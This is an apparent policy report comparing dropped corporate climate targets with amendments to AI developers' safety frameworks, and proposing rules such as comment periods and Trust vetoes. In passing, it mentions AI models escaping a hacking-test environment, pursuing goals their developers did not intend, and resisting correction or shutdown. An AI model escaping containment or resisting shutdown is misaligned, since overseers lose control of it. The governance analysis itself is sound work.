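Unlike BP, Shell and the banks, most companies that drop a climate target don't attract much attention. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It uses data that companies report to CDP, which runs surveys on environmental performance, and includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or purchased energy.

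Of the 1,041 companies studied, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them before the final results were due, without having met them. Finnair's old target, for example, had disappeared from its financial statements by 2020, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

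The companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions, as a group, about as much as the companies that met their targets, and some had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But among those whose outcomes Jiang and colleagues could calculate, 63% would have missed the targets that disappeared. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

Missing a target had almost no visible consequences:

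- The media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances.
- Share prices and trading volumes showed no significant reaction to failures.
- Companies that failed didn't receive significantly worse environmental ratings or media sentiment, or more environmental proposals from shareholders.

Companies gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced climate targets, and could then abandon them with little loss.

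The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing company Gildan, all of which had admitted them in their own reports. FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares did 4% to 6% worse than expected in the days around the articles about them. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that companies that admit failures may suffer more than those that say nothing.

Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure, possibly because companies under more pressure would rather drop a target than report missing it. If so, disclosure rules need to make companies account for their old promises as well as publish their new ones. California's SB 53 partly does this for AI developers by requiring them to justify material changes to the frameworks it covers.

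The study probably overstates how many companies published no results. It checked companies' own sustainability reports only for the 88 that missed their targets, so some of the other 320 may have published their results outside CDP. The companies also chose to set targets and reported their own progress. They had better environmental records than other companies in the CDP data, so the findings may not apply to companies in general.

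### Revisions before the deadline

A company can also change a target long before it is due. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) compiles the targets that 2,986 US companies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the companies with at least one emissions target, 83% had revised one before its target year. About 15% of the revisions made the level of the target more ambitious, 42% made it less ambitious and 44% left it the same.

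About three-quarters of the revisions that changed the level lowered it. Zhu similarly found that three-quarters of the material changes to existing promises in AI safety frameworks weakened, removed or relocated the promise. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the climate study counts numerical targets and Zhu's counts individual commitments.

A target's ambition also depends on its deadline. PepsiCo made its net-zero goal much weaker by moving it from 2040 to 2050, even though the level stayed the same. A smaller cut with an earlier deadline could be stricter than the target it replaced.

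Counting companies that still have a target can hide these changes. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 92% of the 4,062 governments and companies it follows had the same or a similar target status as the year before. But among the 50 largest listed companies, which it examined more closely, more had weakened or dropped emissions targets than had strengthened them. Some had kept a net-zero goal while weakening interim milestones, covering fewer emissions or turning a commitment into an aspiration. Anthropic similarly narrowed its promise to delay development by changing the definition of a "highly capable" model.

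Eco-Business' *Companies are not ditching net zero* argues that many companies are withdrawing carbon neutrality claims they couldn't support, which makes their promises more honest. AI developers can likewise argue that withdrawing thresholds they can't measure makes their safety frameworks more honest.

### How far the comparison holds

Climate pledges and safety frameworks are both voluntary and expensive to keep. Companies defend weakening them by pointing to competitors, and their own boards or executives can usually approve the change. Because of these similarities, the climate record supports three fairly modest conclusions about amending safety frameworks. People who approved the original promise may get no say in its replacement, as happened to BP's shareholders. A vote held after the company has announced its new plan is likely to confirm that plan. A company may also face no consequences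 for dropping a promise unless someone has to report what happened to it.

Outsiders can check a climate target more easily than most promises about AI. They can compare BP's output in 2030 with its output in 2019, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on the company's own estimates. Safety promises may therefore disappear even more easily than emissions targets, although only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, and researchers read them far more closely than anyone read most of the 1,041 companies' targets.

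Climate pledges also have outside validators. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks companies' targets against its standards and lists them on a public dashboard. More than 10,000 companies had validated targets by February 2026, according to BSR, a sustainability consultancy. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but no organisation validates AI developers' thresholds on a similar scale. SBTi did not validate oil and gas companies' targets, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so the BP and Shell cases can't show whether a validator would have made their targets harder to drop.

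The biggest difference between climate pledges and AI safety frameworks is speed. BP gave up its target five years before the deadline, leaving plenty of time for investors to object and governments to respond. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in July 2026 and announced in November that it had met the threshold. That whole period could easily have fallen between two annual shareholder meetings.

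These climate cases don't show what would happen if a company needed approval from a body with no financial stake in it. BP's and Shell's boards answered to stockholders, and the banking alliance's members voted on rules that they themselves had to follow. The cases also don't show how a notice period would work, because BP and Shell announced finished strategies instead of publishing drafts for the public to criticise.

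## Public notice and comment as a model for amendments

BP and Shell announced climate strategies that were already finished, whereas a US federal agency that wants to change a regulation usually has to publish a draft first and let anyone criticise it. This duty comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. The duty applies to amending or repealing a rule as well as writing a new one (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

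### How an agency changes a rule

The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone interested can then send in written data, views or arguments. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.

Under the Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it makes a relevant point that, if true, would call for a different rule. The agency therefore needs to respond only once to identical letters, however many it receives.

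The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. It can skip the comment period or the wait if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Outsiders can also petition an agency to change a rule, whereas none of the developers' amendment clauses lets an outsider start an amendment.

The U.S. Code (2023) exempts a rule that "relieves a restriction" from the 30-day wait, an exemption that would be dangerous for AI developers to copy. It makes sense for an agency, because a factory needs time to prepare for a stricter pollution limit but not for a looser one. But an AI developer writes the restrictions it has to obey, and other people bear the risk when it loosens them. If a developer copied the Act word for word, it would have to wait before tightening its framework but could loosen it as soon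 as it had answered the comments.

### Reversals and reinterpretations

For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally tolerated a single swear word on live television. It changed this policy in 2004 and later found that Fox had broadcast indecent material when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at two awards shows. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. It held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing its position and must have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to convince a court that the new policy is better than the old one.

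As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) explains, an agency needs a fuller justification when its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

This standard is fairly easy to meet, but none of xAI's four revisions met it, because xAI published them without a description. Anthropic would usually meet it, since it normally gives reasons.

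The procedure also has a large gap, because the Act exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law. In 2006 the Labor Department told mortgage lenders that their loan officers generally weren't entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed that interpretation without inviting comments. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the exemption allowed this. A developer with the same exemption could avoid comments by reinterpreting its framework, as Anthropic arguably did with its placeholder tests.

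### Version 3.4 with a comment period

Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for automated AI research is a good test of the procedure because it was important, technical and close to a decision it could affect. The table assumes a 30-day comment period, two weeks for Anthropic to answer and a 30-day wait.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Proposal | Anthropic publishes the old and new definitions, its reasons, and the decisions that the change could affect |
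| 7 August | Comments close | Anthropic sends the comments to the board and the Trust |
| 21 August | Decision | The board votes, and Anthropic publishes the final text with its answers |
| 20 September | Effective date | The new definition applies |

METR would probably have commented, since it was about to review Anthropic's research on exactly this subject. So might GovAI, Anthropic's competitors and some of its own staff, who would need permission to comment publicly or a way to do it anonymously. Anthropic would have had to answer at least four questions:

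- Why was the company replacing a definition that it had adopted only in April?
- Why should steady progress not count if it would have been far slower without AI?
- Why did the test change from whether a trend "could lead to" greater acceleration to whether it "seems likely to"?
- Could any current model cross the old threshold but not the new one?

In its changelog, Anthropic at least partly answered the second question but not the third. An answer to the fourth would have been the most useful, because the company's result was so close to the threshold. With an honest answer in August, the public would have known before the new definition applied whether the change of baseline mattered.

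The delay would have had little effect on Anthropic beyond a greater chance of a full outside review of its August Risk Report. The new definition would still have taken effect before the company announced in November that it had met the threshold.

The same procedure would have been more inconvenient earlier in the year, when it would have delayed Anthropic's clarification of what "doubling" meant from 2 April to 15 June. But the company might not have needed that amendment if it had first published version 3.0 as a draft, because outside readers found the ambiguity soon after publication. Their finding is the best evidence that comments on a framework would be useful.

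### No court to enforce it

Agencies answer comments carefully because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. A developer that ignored the comments it invited would mainly risk embarrassment.

An outside reviewer could do part of what courts do. Anthropic's yearly compliance reviewer, for example, could check whether the company had answered each significant comment. Judging the quality of the answers would be much harder, and a reviewer can't cancel an amendment.

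Even when courts can review their rules, agencies may not listen equally to everyone. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. An AI developer would have even more reason to favor its large customers and investors.

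Secrecy is another difficulty. Courts have generally expected agencies to disclose the studies behind a proposal, because people can't usefully criticise evidence they can't see. Anthropic could have shown METR the private estimates behind its August Risk Report, which METR later read anyway, and published METR's comment with the sensitive figures removed. Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the proposed wording, because the company will publish the final wording.

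### Emergencies

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to wait 74 days to fix it, but an exception for urgent changes can easily become the normal route. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, agencies issued about half of their final regulatory actions in 1997 without first publishing a proposal. Most of these seem to have been administrative or technical, though some were significant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) reports that agencies have often used the exception to carry out a new president's freeze on regulations, which is more a political priority than an emergency.

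One compromise is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments (ACUS, *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*). ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, advised agencies in 1983 to keep emergency rules as narrow as possible and to replace them with rules that had gone through the full procedure. It also suggested inviting comments in advance on the criteria for emergencies likely to recur.

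This approach would have suited OpenAI in August 2026. The company could have added its new controls on Astra to the Preparedness Framework immediately, as interim text, and invited comments over the next month. Outsiders could have asked whether those controls were the missing standard for Critical models.

Comments after the fact are a weaker check, however. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had requested comments on 77 major rules in its sample that they issued without a proposal. For 26 of those rules, the agencies never issued a follow-up rule or otherwise responded to the comments. A developer could reduce this problem by making interim text expire unless the developer answers the comments by a fixed date, and by using the exception only to tighten its rules.

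### Does the procedure slow agencies down?

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the law professor Thomas McGarity, makes the best-known case that courts, Congress and the White House had added so many demands to a simple procedure that rulemaking had "ossified". He wrote that agencies spent years defending a rule against every possible objection, hesitated to start new ones and left outdated ones alone. They also turned to less formal methods, such as policy statements. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had described something similar at the federal car safety regulator, which moved from writing standards to ordering recalls after it lost in court.

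The Yackees tested the argument with data. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) examined federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements didn't seem to interfere much with agencies' ability to issue rules, most of them in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious ossification.

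Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied the same year in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that most of the rules in the Interior study were minor and uncontroversial, while ossification mainly affects important rules that powerful groups oppose. This is a fair criticism. It is also hard to count the rules that agencies never proposed because the process looked too burdensome.

An amendment to a capability threshold is more like the contested rules that worry Pierce than the routine rules that make up most of the Interior data. But much of McGarity's explanation depends on review by judges and the White House, which a private procedure lacks. With no court involved, a developer could answer ten good objections in a few pages without preparing for a lawsuit, which makes the procedure faster but also weaker.

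A developer might still respond to a comment period by writing vaguer rules that seldom need amending, or by moving details into documents that the procedure doesn't cover. Either would be worse than a delay of two or three months.

### Private organisations that publish drafts

Private bodies that write technical standards already use a form of notice and comment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards for products such as electrical equipment. These organisations must announce a proposed standard, allow at least 30 days for comments, try to resolve objections and tell each objector in writing what they decided and why. Objectors can appeal. For safety standards, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on the body that votes.

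ANSI can withdraw accreditation from an organisation that breaks these rules, so a private procedure can be enforced without a court. AI developers have no comparable accreditation. A developer consulting on its framework would also be judging objections to its own behaviour, whereas a standards body writes rules for a whole industry.

Meta's Oversight Board is a closer parallel to a company consulting on its own policies. Meta created the board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board invites public comments, and its rulings on individual posts are binding. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. In April, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its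 regular procedure. Years of following a procedure did not ensure that Meta would use it for one of its most important changes.

Enough people would probably comment on an AI developer's draft. The AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation on the EU Code, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Code also covers copyright and transparency, so some of these people had no interest in catastrophic risks. Industry groups complained that six weeks over the summer was too short for the opening consultation, and the EU added two more, according to The Decoder. Thirty days should be enough to comment on a change to one definition, but probably not on a complete rewrite such as version 3.0.

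The nearest example from an AI developer is Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which would require them never to resist correction or shutdown. Microsoft published the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026, and Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that the code would guide development from 2027. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company had consulted experts and wanted six weeks of public feedback before using the code to train models. Microsoft also said some questions were still open, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state.

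Six weeks from that date fell in late October. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a revised code or a summary of the comments by early December, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the feedback changed anything. If Microsoft releases the final text without answering the main objections, it will have adopted only the easier part of the agencies' procedure, which is asking for comments.

The code governs how models behave, and Microsoft has a separate safety framework for the most dangerous capabilities. In the February 2026 version, Microsoft lists conversations with outside experts as one of the ways it looks for new risks. Those conversations could improve the framework, but they don't give the public a draft to criticise.

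## Proposals for making amendments harder

A comment period gives outsiders time to criticise a draft amendment, but the developer can still adopt it. To make amendments harder to pass, the developer has to change the amendment clause's rules on who must agree, how long the developer must wait or which models the new text covers.

Most critics of Anthropic and OpenAI have argued about what the companies changed, not about the procedure for making changes. GovAI, for example, wanted Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, but proposed no change to the amendment clause. Many of the ideas below therefore come from company law, privacy law and investor campaigns.

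### Who must agree

The simplest proposal is to give Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) a veto over amendments. Anthropic would replace "in consultation with the LTBT" with "with the approval of the LTBT" in its amendment clause. The company already needs the Trust's approval for outside reviewers and some Risk Reports. With a veto, the trustees could stop a change without replacing any directors, so management would have to negotiate the draft with them.

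The main objection is that a few part-time trustees, most without technical training, could block a correction because they didn't understand it, or hold it up by failing to respond. A deadline would solve the second problem, for example by letting a change go ahead unless the Trust objects in writing within 14 days, but it wouldn't prevent an ill-informed veto.

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. But it was describing a system that would also cover its competitors, and it might reasonably refuse an outside veto that applied only to itself.

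Another option is to require a board supermajority, as some corporate charters do. On the seven-seat board that Anthropic had in October 2026, a two-thirds rule would mean five votes. Blocking an amendment currently takes all four of the Trust's directors, but under this rule any three of them could do it. If one of their seats were empty, the chief executive could break a 3–3 tie under the October charter. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment would need four of the six votes, so it would fail. However, if the rule covered every change, the three other directors could use it to block a stricter policy.

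Anthropic could instead let only independent directors vote. This would exclude Dario and Daniela Amodei and leave five voters, four of them chosen by the Trust when its seats are full. Those directors could still hear the executives' arguments before voting. However, a director who is independent of management can still care a great deal about the share price.

Some of BP's investors wanted a stockholder vote on its climate targets. A similar vote at Anthropic would do little to make amendments harder because the founders control most of the votes on general matters.

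### When a change takes effect and what it covers

A waiting period would delay a change without letting anyone block it. If a looser rule took effect 60 days after publication, a company couldn't use it for a model it planned to release the following week. But a bad rule would also stay in force for two more months, and the company might have to delay a release or admit that it was breaking its own policy.

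Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that loosening the policy at the last possible moment could have encouraged a race to the bottom much more than a principled revision did. His argument supports early publication, and a compulsory wait would push every company towards revising early.

A waiting period could apply only to changes that loosen the framework. Mowshowitz's higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event has a similar purpose. Karnofsky would probably object, because he wants people to judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening is bad. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but no procedure can test a company's reasons directly. Loosening rules saves companies money much more often than tightening them does, so it makes sense to examine loosening more closely.

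Loosening a framework does not always increase danger, though. Suppose a framework requires a hacking test for every new model, and a model escapes from the test environment, as OpenAI's models did. The company should stop the test that day, even though dropping a promised test loosens the framework. A one-way rule would therefore need an exception that lets executives suspend a harmful test or safeguard for perhaps two weeks, as long as they tell the Trust immediately.

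A ban on retroactive loosening would keep any model already in training under the old text, much as the FTC tries to keep old data under the privacy promises in force when it was collected. The company would then gain nothing for its next release by loosening a rule just beforehand. But some promises, such as staff access to Risk Reports, apply to the whole company, and it would make little sense to follow the old rule for one model and the new rule for another. A company could also evade the ban by retraining an old model slightly and calling it new, so the ban would have to cover models derived from earlier ones.

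### Outside review of the draft

A one-way rule requires someone to decide which changes loosen the framework. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it tightens or loosens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement, although it doesn't show which edits matter.

SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have produced complete lists of changes. Developers did not fully describe 60% of the material changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. Readers also need the old text. According to Zhu, Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it.

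An outside reviewer could check the list of changes before the board votes and publish an opinion on each one. The AI Office already receives updates from developers that follow the EU Code and could do the same after the vote.

Karnofsky explains why Anthropic has been cautious about outside review of its Risk Reports. A reviewer sees highly sensitive information, and the company has little recourse if the reviewer criticises it unreasonably. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Secrecy is a much smaller problem in reviews of draft amendments.

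### Anthropic's eight amendments under four rules

The table applies four of these rules to each of Anthropic's amendments. In the table, each 60-day wait starts on the date the amendment actually took effect, and a one-way wait lets the stricter parts of a mixed amendment take effect immediately. The counts for versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 come from Zhu, and "looser" includes promises that Anthropic removed or moved.

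| Version | Direction | Trust must approve | 60-day wait for every change | 60-day wait for loosening only | Models already in training keep the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Mixed: 47 looser, 10 stricter, 22 new | Could be blocked | Delayed to 14 December 2024 | Looser parts delayed | Existing models keep three-monthly tests |
| 2.1 | Mixed | Could be blocked | Delayed to 30 May 2025 | New thresholds untouched; dropped promise delayed | Opus 4 probably keeps the dropped promise about defining tests |
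| 2.2 | Looser | Could be blocked | Delayed to 13 July 2025 | Delayed to 13 July 2025 | Opus 4 keeps the promise about insiders |
| 3.0 | Mixed: 56 looser, 4 stricter, 26 new | Could be blocked | Delayed to 25 April 2026 | Looser parts delayed | Existing models keep the promise of acceptable risk |
| 3.1 | Mostly looser: 4 looser, 1 new | Could be blocked | Delayed to 1 June 2026 | Looser parts delayed | Existing models keep the old research threshold where it is stricter |
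| 3.2 | Stricter | Almost certainly approved | Delayed to 28 June 2026 | Untouched | Untouched |
| 3.3 | Partly looser, partly unclear | Could be blocked | Delayed to 25 July 2026 | Depends on who classifies it | Depends on who classifies it |
| 3.4 | Mostly looser, partly stricter | Could be blocked | Delayed to 6 September 2026 | Looser parts delayed | Existing models keep April's research threshold; company-wide rules untouched |

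The veto column is speculative, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how the trustees would have voted. They would very likely have accepted version 3.2, since it gave them more power. A waiting period for every amendment would have delayed those powers by two months for no good reason, which is a strong argument for delaying only changes that loosen the rules.

Version 2.2 would have been the easiest amendment to handle, because either a one-way wait or a ban on retroactive loosening would have kept Claude Opus 4 under the earlier promise about insiders when it was released. Karnofsky reports that some people understood the old security standard as a promise to protect model weights even from sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to them. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. If their reading was right, Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the promise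 without delaying Opus 4.

Amendments that tighten some parts of a framework and loosen others are harder to classify. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic introduced written reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. It also stopped promising to protect models under its lower security standard against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Counting the changes doesn't show whether such a package is stricter overall, because a promise to keep risk acceptable matters more than several new reporting duties. It works better to judge each change separately. If a single promise becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counts it as weakened, and a developer could use the same default.

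But the parts of a package may depend on each other. Version 3.0 introduced the Roadmap and ended the older promises. Karnofsky argues that the Roadmap and those promises were incompatible because staff needed to know which plan to follow. Under a one-way wait, staff would have had both plans from 24 February to 25 April. That would have been awkward, but he concedes that it wouldn't obviously have been wrong to keep the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause, which could have meant a much longer overlap.

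Version 3.3 shows that a loosening can easily look like a technical edit. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised a new analysis whenever it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Under the current text, Anthropic compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, so it has to publish fewer analyses. The new rule avoids repetition, and in the changelog Anthropic says only that version 3.3 "refines" the approach.

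### Would companies promise less?

A company will probably make fewer promises if it expects them to be hard to change. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for these policies, writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. Anthropic took a similar view in Version 3.0 of its policy, rejecting detailed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid".

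Less ambitious promises could make models less safe. Karnofsky believes the old RSP made Claude's defences against chemical and biological misuse stronger than they would otherwise have been. The goal turned out to be achievable, but a cautious drafter facing a strict amendment rule might have left it out.

However, he thinks the policy was effective mostly because employees knew the company had publicly declared its goals, not because the company might have to stop development. If he is right, a company could keep ambitious goals in a document it can revise freely, such as the Roadmap, and reserve the strict procedure for promises it wants the public to rely on. The public would have fewer firm promises but better reason to believe them. GovAI similarly would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow in practice.

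A 60-day wait gives a company little reason to promise less, because it wouldn't have blocked any of Anthropic's eight amendments, but a veto gives it much more reason. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it to a similar degree. If the trustees had refused to release Anthropic from its old promise, the company would have had to accept that slowdown or break its policy. People who wanted Anthropic to pause would call such a veto a success. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause would do more harm than good in the present political environment, and a veto would let the trustees decide who is right.

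### Evasion by interpretation

Stricter amendment rules also make it more tempting for developers to reinterpret a framework instead of amending it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with High cyber capability. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

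A developer could adopt a rule that when it considers its own wording ambiguous, the stricter reading applies until it amends the text. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards or change its framework openly. The rule wouldn't constrain a company that insisted its convenient reading was the only possible one, so an outside reviewer would still be useful.

Companies sometimes change the text without announcing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which developers changed a framework's text but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. An amendment clause should therefore state that the old text stays in force if the company skips the procedure.

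### A rule that protects itself

Suppose Anthropic's policy required a 60-day wait before the board could loosen any part of it. The board could still delete that requirement on Monday and loosen a threshold on Tuesday. To prevent this, the policy could also require a 60-day wait before the board changes the requirement itself.

The board would then have to wait 60 days to delete the requirement. But it could keep the new threshold secret until day 60 and adopt it immediately after the deletion took effect. The public would know that the board was planning something but would have no time to criticise the new threshold. A wait of 180 days for changes to the clause itself would make this route much slower than following the rule.

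A majority of the board could presumably repeal a clause that exists only in a board policy, so the company's charter is a safer place for it. Anthropic could put the amendment procedure there and leave the capability thresholds in the RSP, where they are easier to update. The charter could also bar the board and the founders from removing the procedure without the consent of the Trust, which holds the Class T stock, though enough stockholders acting together could overrule the Trust. The founders would first have to agree to this arrangement.

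Such protection would also make mistakes in the procedure harder to fix. If the charter defined "loosening" badly, Anthropic would need the trustees' permission to correct the definition, even if several trustee seats were empty or the trustees had become hostile to the company. Stockholders could sue over whether a particular edit loosened the RSP. The charter would also have to cover any replacement, or the company could retire the RSP and publish a weaker policy under a new name.

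Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that governments risk entrenching ineffective policies if they respond to AI prematurely. Companies run the same risk with their own rules, although it is smaller if the charter protects only the procedure.
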